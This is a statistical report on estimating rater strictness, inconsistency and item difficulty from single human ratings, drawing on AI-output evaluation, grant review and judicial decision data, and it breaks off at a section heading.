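# Estimating rater strictness and consistency when each item has one human rating

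## Strictness, inconsistency and difficulty in a single rating

People score many things that no instrument can measure, such as school essays, grant applications, translations and, increasingly, the answers and summaries that AI systems write. Each score depends partly on the thing rated and partly on the person who rates it. As early as 1890, Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations, a phrase Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, still uses for the subjectivity in human ratings. Statisticians and test designers have since built models that try to separate these parts of a score. This is easier when several raters score the same item, but often only one does.

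In a dataset that OpenAI released for research on summarisation, trained raters marked news summaries from 1 to 7. The scoring guide described an overall 4 as an acceptable summary with a lot of room for improvement. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reports that fifteen raters did the work and that many summaries were marked by only one of them. Suppose that the average mark is 5 and a summary gets a 4 from its only rater. The summary may be somewhat worse than most, which in rater models makes it a more difficult item. The rater may be strict and give everything about a point less than colleagues would. Or the summary and the rater may both be ordinary, and the rater misread a sentence, was tired, or happened to dislike this summary. We cannot tell from the mark alone which explanation is right.

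### The basic model

The simplest rater model adds the three explanations together. For item i and rater r, the score is

y_ir = μ − d_i − s_r + e_ir

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average score over all items and raters |
| d_i | Difficulty: how far below μ item i would score with a typical rater. For an AI output this is quality with the sign reversed |
| s_r | Strictness: how far below other raters rater r tends to score on the same items. A lenient rater has a negative value |
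| e_ir | Whatever difficulty and strictness leave unexplained in this one score |
| σ_d² | The variance of difficulty across items |
| σ_s² | The variance of strictness across raters |
| σ_r² | The inconsistency of rater r: the variance of e_ir over the items that r scores |

If μ is 5, a score of 4 fits d = 1, s = 1 or e = −1 equally well, with the other two terms at zero in each case. It fits any number of mixtures just as well, such as d = 0.4, s = 0.9 and e = 0.3.

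The same equation applies to any repeated measurement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it with plus signs and use blood pressure as an example. Their version gives every measurement the same error variance, while this one lets σ_r² differ between raters in order to estimate how consistent each rater is.

In this report, "item" means the thing rated, but it can mean something else in the testing literature. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use a Rasch model, a relative of the basic model for ordered categories, to place social media comments, survey questions and raters on one scale. They call each survey question an "item", and its "difficulty" is how hateful a comment must be before raters will choose the higher answers.

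The basic model also has no term for scale use, which is how widely a rater spreads scores. In that model, if one summary is a point better than another, every rater's score goes up by a point. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe raters who keep to the middle of the scale, using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and others who favour the ends. Scale use is separate from strictness, since two raters can have the same average while one spreads scores from 2 to 7 and the other rarely gives anything but 5. The model puts differences in scale use into e_ir, which makes a cautious rater look inconsistent.

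### How much one rating is worth

The variances in the table lead to a single number for the quality of the data. The reliability of a single rating is

σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_s² + σ_e²)

where σ_e² is the average of σ_r² over the raters. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items, and it follows the general definition that ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, take from classical test theory: true variance over true variance plus error variance.

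The examples from here on use the invented values σ_d² = 0.5, σ_s² = 0.2 and σ_e² = 0.8. The reliability is then 0.5/1.5, or one third. If two raters drawn at random scored each item, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.33.

That figure is not unusually bad. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports single-rater reliabilities for AI answers to patients' questions about spinal surgery, ranging from 0.154 for relevance to 0.524 for quality. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 for grant applications. At those values, a funder would have to average the ratings of 6 to 15 reviewers to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "good" reliability.

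Reliability can be low even when the raters are good, because it also depends on σ_d². If the same raters scored summaries from closely matched systems, so that σ_d² was 0.1 instead of 0.5, reliability would drop to 0.09 even though they rated just as carefully.

Many textbooks also define a coefficient that omits σ_s², on the grounds that strictness does not matter if only the order of the items does. They call it "consistency", in a different sense from the one used here. With the invented numbers, it is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. Omitting σ_s² is fine when one person scores every item. When different people score different items, a strict rater's items rank lower than they should, and omitting σ_s² makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

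### What the leftover term contains

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein sort unwanted variation between judges into three kinds, and Hesselberg and colleagues apply the scheme to grant review. Level noise is a stable difference in strictness, meaning how high or low people score. Pattern noise is a judge's particular taste, as when one reviewer is always harder on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores the same reviewer would give the same proposal on two days.

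The basic model has a separate term for strictness and combines taste and occasion in e_ir. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, divides noise the same way. In its formula, total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and pattern noise includes occasion noise.

When each item has one rating, the scores cannot separate a rater's taste from day-to-day variation, because the two appear only as a sum. Liljequist and colleagues explain that the sum of two independent, normally distributed terms is also normally distributed, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances. Large taste effects with small day-to-day variation therefore produce the same distribution of scores as the reverse. Adding raters would not solve this. In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen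 and van der Ark (2025) point out that even when every rater scores every item, one score per rater-item pair leaves no way to estimate a separate error term. The direct remedy is for the same rater to score the same item again, preferably after forgetting the first score.

So a rater with a high σ_r² may be careless, or may hold firm and defensible opinions that colleagues do not share. Descriptions of the items can reveal some of these opinions. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 expert ratings of 193,128 biomedical papers, about 1.24 per paper. Their model let judges differ in how they weighted features such as novelty. They estimate that these personal weightings account for 49.5% of the variance in ratings, much of which their simpler models had left unexplained.

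### Difficult, hard to judge, and wrong

In ordinary speech, a "difficult" item could be one that scores low or one that people find hard to score. A summary that gets the article's main fact backwards is difficult in the first sense, which d_i measures, because everyone gives it a 2. A summary that is elegant but leaves out half the story might get a 3 from one rater and a 7 from another. Its average is 5, so its d_i is zero, even though it is very hard to judge. The basic model has no term for this second kind of difficulty, because the variance of e_ir depends on the rater and not on the item.

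The meaning of "difficulty" varies between papers. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) uses it in a sense much closer to "hard to judge". It deals with yes-or-no labels, where each item has a true category and difficulty affects the chance that a rater gets it right.

Some evidence suggests that items differ in this respect. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the same application, so a weak application that everyone scores equally low counts as perfect agreement. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1% of the variation in that distance, and reviewers' stable tendencies for only 3.1%. The 24.1% probably overstates how much applications differ in ambiguity, because when only two reviewers score an application, both are always equally far from their average, whether or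 not the application is ambiguous.

A consistent rater can still be wrong. If a rater gives every item a 4, the ratings are perfectly consistent, but we learn nothing about the items from them. The crowdsourcing paper calls raters "spammy" when their answers do not depend on the item, such as someone who says yes 40% of the time whatever the true category. An adversarial rater is worse, saying yes more often when the right answer is no, and may also be very consistent.

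Errors that all raters share are harder to catch. Strictness in this model is relative to the other raters, so if the whole group is a point too generous, the extra point is included in μ. If the whole group overvalues long summaries, the effect of length is included in d_i as if it were quality. Eckes notes that high agreement and consistency can coexist with low accuracy. To find a shared error, an analyst needs evidence from outside the group, such as benchmark scores agreed on by experts.

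### One rating per item, or one from every rater

In a complete design, where every rater scores every item, strictness and difficulty can be separated mostly by taking averages. Any two raters have scored the same items, so the difference between their averages reflects strictness and some noise, which averaging reduces. Likewise, the difference between two items' averages reflects difficulty, because the same raters scored both. When each item has only one rating, a rater's low average may come from strictness or from a poor batch of items.

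With 15 raters and 600 summaries, the complete design requires 9,000 ratings, while single rating requires 600. Ten Hove and colleagues write that researchers often cannot collect complete ratings because of limited funding, the logistics of bringing raters and subjects together, and fatigue. They describe a project with video recordings of 600 children at play. In a pilot, six assistants each rate 20 videos, so that 60 videos get two ratings each. If reliability is high enough, one assistant alone can rate the videos in the main study.

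Single rating can also be the better use of a fixed budget. Suppose the budget covers 600 ratings and the aim is to estimate the average quality of one AI system. With the invented variances, one rating on each of 600 outputs gives a standard error of √(1.3/600), about 0.047 points, while three ratings on each of 200 outputs give √(0.5/200 + 0.8/600), about 0.062. (Strictness adds the same amount under both square roots if the same raters share the work equally.) Rating a new output improves the estimate more than rating an old one again. With single rating, however, no output has a second score to check the first against.

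This matters more in AI work than in school testing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that testing companies use very large pools of trained raters, many of whom have served for a long time, while AI developers often hire raters from crowdsourcing platforms or for temporary projects. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can change the results.

### Latent variables, priors and posteriors

Difficulty and strictness are latent variables, which means an analyst infers them from the scores instead of observing them directly. Sachdeva and Boudol's examples of latent variables are a model's reasoning ability, its helpfulness and the hatefulness of a comment.

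Bayesian inference is one way of doing this. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of the unknown quantity are plausible before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the likelihood, which is how probable the observed scores would be under each possible value, to give an updated distribution called the posterior. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) show that when everything is normally distributed, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the data. Each weight is a precision, which is one divided by a variance.

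The 4 in the earlier example is one point below average. Before the rating, the best guess for the summary's difficulty is 0, with variance 0.5 and so precision 2. The rating alone suggests a difficulty of 1, but strictness and inconsistency add noise with a combined variance of 1.0, which is a precision of 1. The posterior mean is therefore (2 × 0 + 1 × 1)/3, or 0.33. By the same reasoning, 0.13 of the missing point goes to the rater's strictness and 0.53 to the leftover term. The item's share equals the reliability. The posterior standard deviation is 0.58, which leaves a 28% chance that this summary is better than average.

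The rater's other scores help to estimate strictness. Suppose summaries are assigned to raters at random, and this rater averages 0.8 points below the general average over 50 other summaries. The posterior mean for strictness is then about 0.7. With only 5 other summaries it would be about 0.35, because a few low scores could easily come from a batch of bad summaries. This is called partial pooling. The estimate moves towards the group average, and moves further when there are fewer data. If the strictness is 0.7, only 0.3 of the missing point needs another explanation, and the estimate of the summary's difficulty falls from 0.33 to 0.12.

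A hierarchical model does this for all raters and items at once. The scores form the bottom level, and each item's difficulty and each rater's strictness and inconsistency form the level above. The top level contains the distributions those values come from, whose parameters, including σ_d² and σ_s², have priors instead of fixed values. If raters' averages differ little more than chance would produce, the estimate of σ_s² will be small and the model will pull every rater's strictness estimate strongly towards the average. If the raters' averages differ a great deal, the model will adjust the estimates only slightly.

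The worked example treated the three variances as known. An analyst with one rating per item has to estimate them from those ratings or take them from another source, and the ratings alone are not enough to determine all three.

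## What one rating per item can and cannot reveal

Even unlimited ratings could not determine all three variances. Suppose each rater marks thousands of summaries, assigned at random, and no summary goes to more than one rater. Any remaining uncertainty would come from the kind of data, not the amount. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the model's assumptions, would determine its value.

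### What a rater's mean and variance contain

Random assignment gives every rater the same mix of good and bad summaries. Difficulty therefore averages zero over each rater's batch, as does the leftover term, and the basic model reduces to

mean of r's scores = μ − s_r

If Ana averages 5.0 and Ben averages 4.6, Ben is 0.4 points stricter. The means give only relative strictness, so analysts usually set average strictness to zero.

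Strictness lowers all of a rater's scores equally, so it has no effect on how much they vary. Difficulty and the leftover term both do, and because the model treats them as independent, their variances add:

variance of r's scores = σ_d² + σ_r²

Fifteen raters give fifteen of these equations, but there are sixteen unknowns, one inconsistency for each rater plus σ_d². Hiring another rater adds one equation and one unknown, so there is still one equation too few. If Ana and Ben scored the same summaries, their scores would have only the difficulty of those summaries in common, so the covariance between their scores would equal σ_d² and provide the missing equation. With one rating per item, there are no pairs of scores from which to calculate it.

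Suppose Ana's scores have a variance of 1.0 and Ben's have a variance of 1.6. Subtracting one equation from the other removes σ_d², so Ben's inconsistency is 0.6 higher than Ana's. We can identify this difference but not how inconsistent each rater is, as these three possibilities show. The reliabilities leave out strictness, which we already know from the means.

| σ_d² | Ana's inconsistency | Ben's inconsistency | Reliability of Ana's scores | Reliability of Ben's scores |
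|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.63 |

In the top row, all the summaries are equally good, and the variation in both raters' scores is noise. In the bottom row, Ana never makes an error. If difficulty and the leftover term are both normally distributed, all three rows produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no amount of data could distinguish between them.

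σ_d² cannot be above 1.0, because Ana's inconsistency would then be negative. A third rater with a variance of 0.7 would lower that ceiling to 0.7, and the reliability of Ben's scores could then be at most 0.44. But no number of extra raters would raise the floor above zero. Single ratings can sometimes show that a rater is unreliable. They can never show that a rater is reliable.

In the normal model, the summaries can be ranked by estimated difficulty without knowing σ_d², the variance of difficulty. The best estimate of a summary's difficulty is its shortfall from its rater's average, multiplied by σ_d² and divided by the variance of that rater's scores. The variances of the raters' scores are known, and σ_d² is the same for every summary, so its value doesn't affect the order as long as it is above zero. For example, Ana's scores have a variance of 1.0 and Ben's have a variance of 1.6.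 A summary that Ana marks 1.0 below her average ranks as more difficult than one that Ben marks 1.4 below his, because 1.0/1.0 is more than 1.4/1.6. The estimated gap between the two summaries does depend on σ_d², and could be anything from almost nothing to 0.125 points.

Variances take more data to estimate than means do. If Ana and Ben each mark 50 summaries, the standard error of the difference between their means is about 0.23, which is small enough to detect a large gap in strictness. The difference of 0.6 between their variances has a standard error of about 0.38, so it could easily be chance. With 400 summaries each, this standard error falls to about 0.13.

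### Scale use

The comparison of Ana and Ben assumed that both raters stretch the scale equally. To drop that assumption, give each rater a multiplier a_r for differences in difficulty:

y_ir = μ − a_r d_i − s_r + e_ir

The variance of r's scores becomes a_r²σ_d² + σ_r². If σ_d² is 0.5 and Ana's multiplier is 1, her inconsistency is 0.5. The same set of scores then allows two conclusions about Ben. If his multiplier is also 1, his inconsistency is 1.1 and he is the worse rater. If his multiplier is 1.6, real differences between summaries account for 1.28 of his variance and only 0.32 is inconsistency. Ben is then the better rater, with a reliability of 0.8 against Ana's 0.5.

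The ratings also cannot establish which summary is more difficult, because the ranking depends on the raters' multipliers. With equal multipliers, the estimated difficulty is 0.50 for Ana's summary and 0.44 for Ben's. With a multiplier of 1.6 for Ben, the estimate for his summary rises to 0.70, above Ana's.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people in many countries a single question, such as how happy they are. In *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, Padgett (2026) counts four unknowns for each country: the average and the variance of real happiness, how strongly answers respond to it, and the noise. The answers provide only a mean and a variance. Padgett concludes that nobody can estimate the reliability of such a question from the answers alone. Answers from India seemed to track happiness less closely than answers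 elsewhere, but Padgett notes that Indians may just vary more in how they respond. Indonesians gave higher answers, which could mean that they are happier or that they tend to choose higher numbers.

Padgett's approach is to add a penalty that pulls the countries' values towards each other, and to repeat the analysis with many penalty strengths to see which differences remain. This is a reasonable check on how much the assumption matters, but the information still comes from the penalty.

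### When assignment is not random

The Indonesian example has a further difficulty, which is that nobody assigned people to countries at random. Among raters, the equivalent is a supervisor who sends the awkward items to the most experienced person. The difference between two raters' means is then

Ana's mean − Ben's mean = (Ben's strictness − Ana's strictness) + (average difficulty of Ben's items − average difficulty of Ana's items)

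and the scores give only the total. The variances suffer as well. A rater who receives an unusually varied batch will have widely spread scores and look inconsistent.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 recordings that reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when another joined and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, the new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's. That gap would lower the average of a shared batch by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent had not changed. In the raw scores, the agent seemed to stop improving when the new reviewer arrived, but after adjustment for reviewers, it had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

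The adjustment depends on recordings within a batch being assigned to reviewers without regard to difficulty, and on each reviewer's strictness staying constant over time. If the new reviewer's recordings had been 0.3 standard deviations worse, the real gap in strictness would be 0.49 and the adjustment would overstate the improvement.

Assignment is often random within groups but not between them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, describe the US Patent Office, which sorts applications by technology and sends each to a unit of specialist examiners. Within a unit, the choice of examiner is close to random, so an analyst can compare an examiner's rate of granting patents with the unit's average. The paper calls the difference relative leniency. Suppose one examiner grants 70% of applications in a unit that averages 75%, and another grants 55% in a unit that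 averages 45%. The first is stricter than their colleagues and the second is more lenient, but these rates don't show which of the two is stricter overall, because the units may receive applications of very different quality.

### Yes-or-no ratings

Many ratings have only two values, such as acceptable or unacceptable, and these contain even less information. If a rater marks a proportion p of items acceptable, the variance of the ratings is p(1 − p), so it gives no information beyond the mean.

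Legal scholars met this problem in courts where a single judge decides each case. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, asked how often two judges would disagree if both heard the same case. Fischman calls this "inconsistency", which, unlike σ_r², includes differences in strictness. Suppose both judges find for the plaintiff in half of their cases. They might do so in the same cases and never disagree, or in opposite halves and always disagree. If each decided by coin toss, they would disagree half the time.

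With other rates, the possible range is narrower. Let p and q be the proportions of cases in which the two judges would say yes, and let b be the proportion in which both would. One judge alone says yes in p − b of cases and the other alone in q − b, so

disagreement = p + q − 2b

The judges' rates reveal p and q but not b. They do limit it. Both judges cannot say yes more often than the one who says yes less often, so b is at most the smaller of p and q. If p + q is more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable, so b is at least p + q − 1, and otherwise it can be zero. Putting these limits into the formula gives

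|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

Votes on the US Supreme Court provide a check, because the justices vote on the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg voted liberal and Thomas conservative in 37% of cases, and the reverse was true in 4%. The disagreement rate would have been the minimum of 33% if Thomas had never voted liberal when Ginsburg voted conservative.

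In this example the true level of disagreement was near the minimum, but Fischman explains how it could be as high as the maximum in other settings. If the parties settle all the strong and weak cases, judges see only the close ones. Judges who agree about which disputes are strong may then have no common ranking of the cases that reach them.

The same method works for a whole court. If seven judges say yes in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases, the minimum average disagreement is the average difference between their rates over all 21 pairs, which is 21%. Disagreement is greatest when the yes votes are spread as evenly as possible across cases. The rates add up to 2.3 yes votes per case, so 70% of cases would get two and 30% would get three. A case with two yes votes has 2 × 5 = 10 disagreeing pairs, and a case with three has 3 × 4 = 12. The maximum average disagreement is therefore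 10.6 pairs out of 21, or 50.5%.

Single ratings can even set a minimum on how often judges are wrong. Fischman treats the correct answers like the votes of one more judge, whose rate is unknown. If the correct rate is 30%, a judge who says yes in 60% of cases must be wrong in at least 30% of all cases. For the seven judges, the average of these minimum error rates is lowest if the correct rate equals the middle judge's 30%. So if every case has one right answer and the judges share the work equally, they must be wrong in at least 13% of cases on average. If none of the judges is ever wrong, at least half of the cases must have no single right answer, because the judges' rates run from 10% to 60%.

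These bounds hold only if cases are randomly assigned and the set of cases studied does not depend on who decided them. A study that used only published opinions would fail the second condition if some judges publish more often than others. Dividing the cases by type can narrow the bounds and never widens them. Suppose one judge jails 50% of defendants in violence cases and 60% in drug cases, while another jails 70% and 50%. If the two types are equally common, the overall rates are 55% and 60%, which implies only that the judges would disagree in at least 5% of cases. Within the types, they must disagree in at least 20% of violence cases and 10% of drug cases, or 15% overall. Second decisions on the same cases can also help, as *Judicial Errors* found for Canadian refugee appeals.

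### Why the Dawid–Skene method finds every rater perfect

A common way to estimate the quality of people who label data for machine learning is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true category and that each rater has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that gives the chance of each answer for each true category. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

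The true categories and the matrices are both unknown, so the method alternates between estimating each. It starts by treating the majority vote on each item as provisionally true. It then counts how often each rater's answers match these majority votes, which gives a matrix for each rater. Next it uses the matrices to revise the categories, giving more weight to raters who did well. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

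Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* that when each item has one label, the majority vote is that label. Every rater therefore matches the provisional truth on every item and gets a matrix with no errors. When the method then revises the categories, it treats every rater as error-free, so it keeps every label and stops.

When each item has only one rating, an estimate of a rater's accuracy comes entirely from the assumptions it starts with. Suppose a rater says yes to 40% of items. The rater could be perfect, if 40% of the items are truly yes. The rater could also be right 80% of the time, if a third of the items are truly yes, or could be saying yes 40% of the time without looking at the items.

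The method can even produce estimates that are inconsistent with the labels. Suppose two raters receive random items, and one says yes 40% of the time and the other 60%. They cannot both be perfect, because both batches contain the same share of true yeses. A model in which both raters ignore the items fits the labels better, yet the method still estimates that both are perfect. Different starting values would give a different answer, but many others would fit equally well. Khetan and colleagues address this by using the content of the items. They compare each rater's labels with the predictions of a model trained on the items and their labels.

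### What the shape of the scores can add

So far the argument has used only means and variances. An analyst who also makes assumptions about the shape of the score distribution can get an answer. Suppose that rater errors are symmetric, so raters are as likely to score too high as too low, but summary quality is skewed, with most summaries decent and a few terrible. Any skew in the scores must then come from the summaries.

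The average cubed shortfall from a rater's mean is a convenient measure of lopsidedness. Like variances, these averages add when the terms are independent, and symmetric errors contribute zero. If difficulty follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, its average cube is 2σ_d³. Suppose the average for Ana's scores is 0.71. Then σ_d³ is about 0.35 and σ_d² is about 0.5, so half of her variance comes from real differences between summaries.

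But if the tail is milder, with an average cube of σ_d³ instead of 2σ_d³, the same scores imply that σ_d² is 0.79, and the reliability of Ana's scores rises from 0.50 to 0.79. If the errors are lopsided, perhaps because raters sometimes miss a summary's good points but rarely imagine extra ones, σ_d² could be zero. An analyst would have to know the shape of the errors to choose between these answers, and cannot learn it from single ratings.

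The scale also makes scores lopsided. In Zhang and Esposito's data, reviewers scored nine aspects of each interview, such as latency and audio quality. For the median aspect, more than 90% of recordings received full marks. Scores like these have a long lower tail, whatever the distribution of quality, because none can exceed the maximum.

Models for ordered categories get less information from the shape of the rating distribution. They assume an underlying continuous score and estimate the cut-points between adjacent ratings, such as 3 and 4. The six cut-points on a seven-point scale are enough to reproduce any one rater's proportions of each rating exactly. Sharing the cut-points between raters allows comparisons, but Padgett notes that each group's average and spread are then only relative to a reference group. Under the usual assumption that everything is normally distributed, the shape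 contains no information about σ_d².

### Is a strict rater strict on every item?

The basic model gives each rater one strictness value for all items. Suppose a rater is 1.4 points too strict on long summaries and of average strictness on short ones. If half of the summaries are long, the rater is 0.7 points too strict on average. Adding 0.7 to every score then leaves the scores of long summaries 0.7 too low and those of short ones 0.7 too high. The changes in strictness also add 0.49 to the variance of this rater's scores, which the basic model counts as inconsistency. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) similarly defines a rater's consistency as how little the rater's severity varies from one person to the next.

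Economists often estimate how prison or bail affects people by comparing those who happened to get a strict judge with those who happened to get a lenient one. The comparison is easiest to interpret if the stricter of two judges is stricter in every case. Economists call this assumption of uniform strictness "monotonicity". To test it directly, a researcher needs cases that several judges have decided.

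In *Monotonicity among Judges* (*American Economic Review*, 2026), Sigstad studied courts where judges sit in panels. For each pair of judges, Sigstad identified the one who was usually stricter and counted the disagreements in which that judge was more lenient.

| Court | Share of pairwise disagreements that go against the usual order |
|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 10% |
| Norwegian appeal courts | 11% |
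| São Paulo criminal trials | 15% |
| São Paulo appeals with five judges | 16% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 20% |

So the usual order is right in 80% to 90% of disagreements. But a panel contains many pairs, and the assumption fails for a case if even one pair is reversed. It failed in 35% of cases in the São Paulo appeal court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in the Brazilian Superior Court. Sigstad's summary for the public, *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School), gives the figure as up to 50% of the cases in which judges disagree.

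Some of these reversals may be slips rather than lasting differences in taste, because each judge voted only once on each case. Reversals are more common between judges of similar strictness. If one judge sides with the prosecution in 80% of cases and another in 10%, the more lenient judge can be the one siding with the prosecution in at most 11% of their disagreements. When two judges are almost equally strict, knowing who is stricter on average barely helps predict who will be stricter in a given case.

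Judges may also behave differently in a panel. Sigstad applied Fischman's minimum to the first votes in the São Paulo appeal court, which are close to independent, and found that pairs of judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases. When they sat together, they disagreed in 0.6%. The judges who voted later mostly followed the first. This deference would distort the shares in the table if it suppressed one kind of disagreement more than the other. As far as Sigstad could tell from types of crime, it reduced both kinds to about a twentieth of what they would otherwise have been.

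The most worrying result for single-rated data comes from an appendix, where Sigstad deleted the case identifiers, so that each vote looked like a separate decision in a randomly assigned case, and ran the standard tests of monotonicity. Judges who were strict on drug crimes were also strict on other crimes, as monotonicity requires. A test of individual pairs found that Justice Stevens, usually stricter than Justice Ginsburg, was more lenient in Fourth Amendment cases, but one such result among 40 could be chance. Another test rejected monotonicity when Sigstad pooled the panels, but pooling requires a further assumption that cannot hold in these courts, and the test did not reject within panels. The tests thus missed reversals that were present in more than a third of cases, even though they had more data than a real single-rated study would, since Sigstad kept every judge's vote on every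 case.

The tests fail because they detect only reversals that change an average. If Ben is stricter than Ana on most long summaries and more lenient on a few of them, his average for long summaries still looks strict. Dividing items into finer groups may not help much, since in São Paulo reversals were only slightly less common within narrow types of crime than within broad ones. In *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs*, Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés (2026) have registered an experiment on this question with Polish prosecutors. Some groups will see only shoplifting cases and others a mixture of crimes, which should show how much of the disagreement arises within a single type.

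Sigstad does not think the reversals undermine research on courts. They largely cancel out, because the judges who vote for the prosecution in a case are usually stricter on average than those who do not. This weaker condition failed in only 4% of US Supreme Court cases and 11% of São Paulo appeals. But Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, shows mathematically that judges who use Bayesian reasoning to weigh evidence can violate it when the evidence is symmetric and they have no strong presumption either way.

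For ratings, the cancelling helps with averages and much less with single items. Under random assignment, a rater's mean still gives the rater's average strictness, however much that strictness varies between items. An analyst who uses it to correct the mark of one summary assumes that the rater was about as strict on that summary as on the others. The percentages come from judges' votes and may not apply to scoring summaries. But in the study of biomedical papers, personal weightings accounted for about half of the variance in ratings, which suggests that the problem is not confined to courts.

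## Extra information that separates strictness from inconsistency

When fifteen raters each mark a different set of summaries, the analyst has one equation too few to solve for all the unknowns. Rating every summary a second time would supply the missing equation but double the cost. Some cheaper sources of information need no extra ratings, but they don't all determine the same unknown. The table lists the sources roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

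| Extra information | What it can fix |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, with a record of who rated what | Relative strictness |
| Items grouped by source, such as the AI system that wrote them | Relative scale use, and a minimum for σ_d² |
| Several criteria scored for each item | A maximum for σ_d² |
| A second rater for some items | σ_d², and through it every rater's inconsistency |
| Items with agreed scores | Strictness against an outside standard, and inconsistency |
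| The same rater scoring an item again | The day-to-day part of inconsistency |
| A later outcome | How well each rater tells good items from bad |

### Random assignment and shared sources

Assigning items to raters at random and recording who rated each one is enough to compare raters' strictness by their average ratings. The comparison fails when people depart from the random assignment, for instance by swapping items they find awkward. Comparing the length or subject of each rater's items will reveal some of these changes, but only in recorded features.

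Grouping adds a little more. Suppose the summaries come from several AI systems and every rater marks some from each. No summary has two ratings, but each system has ratings from everyone. Split difficulty into the average for the system and whatever is particular to the summary:

d_i = D_g + w_i

Ana's and Ben's average scores for the same system both include D_g, so the covariance between their averages across systems gives the variance of D_g. If that variance is 0.2, σ_d² must be at least 0.2, whereas ungrouped single ratings allowed it to be zero. Ana's scores have a variance of 1.0, so her inconsistency is at most 0.8. Within a system, the analyst still cannot separate w_i from the rater's error.

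The groups also help estimate how widely each rater spreads their scores. If one system beats another by 0.5 points in Ana's scores and by 0.8 in Ben's, Ben's multiplier appears to be 1.6 times Ana's. This assumes that neither rater prefers a particular system's style. If Ben simply likes the better system's style, he will seem to stretch the scale, and two or three systems are too few to distinguish that preference from a larger multiplier.

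When every rater marks the same number of items from each source, strictness cancels out of comparisons between sources. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams that used generative AI, all four raters scored every team's submission. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but adjusting for strictness didn't change the team scores. Their estimates of how much better one experimental condition was than another still ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 standard deviations, because a balanced design doesn't remove noise or differences in taste.

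### Several criteria from one rater

Many scoring forms ask for separate marks for accuracy, coverage and coherence, but three marks from one person are not equivalent to one mark from each of three people.

Suppose Ana's marks on each criterion have a variance of 1.3, and the covariance between any two criteria is 0.9. If the marks were independent ratings of one underlying quality, σ_d² would be 0.9 and the reliability of Ana's marks would be 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. But Ana may form an overall impression first and let it colour everything. When that impression is wrong, all three marks are wrong together. With h² for the variance of this shared error,

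covariance between criteria = σ_d² + h²

Values of 0.5 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.9 and 0, but they lower the reliability to 0.38. Adding criteria would not help, because the same impression would affect the new ones too.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines a halo effect as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. This is hard to measure because good summaries are often both accurate and complete, so those sub-scores would correlate even without a halo effect. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts scored AI responses, and their marks for the severity of possible harm and for its likelihood correlated at 0.914. The paper concludes that they relied on an overall sense of risk. Their marks for empathy and for keeping proper boundaries correlated at 0.397 for one expert, 0.901 for another and 0.051 for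 the third. Differences that large are better evidence of a rater effect than a high correlation alone, because the real relationship between two qualities does not depend on who is scoring.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared five people with an AI judge on 73 responses. The people's scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) correlated at 0.71 with their reverse-scored refusal ratings, while the AI judge's correlated at 0.07. The paper does not settle whether the people should have distinguished the two traits more, and the low correlation does not show that the AI judge was right.

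When there are several criteria, it is better to divide them between people, so that Ana marks a summary's accuracy and Ben marks its coverage. Each criterion still has one rating, but one person's impression of the summary no longer affects both marks. However, two people have to read the summary.

### A second rater for some items

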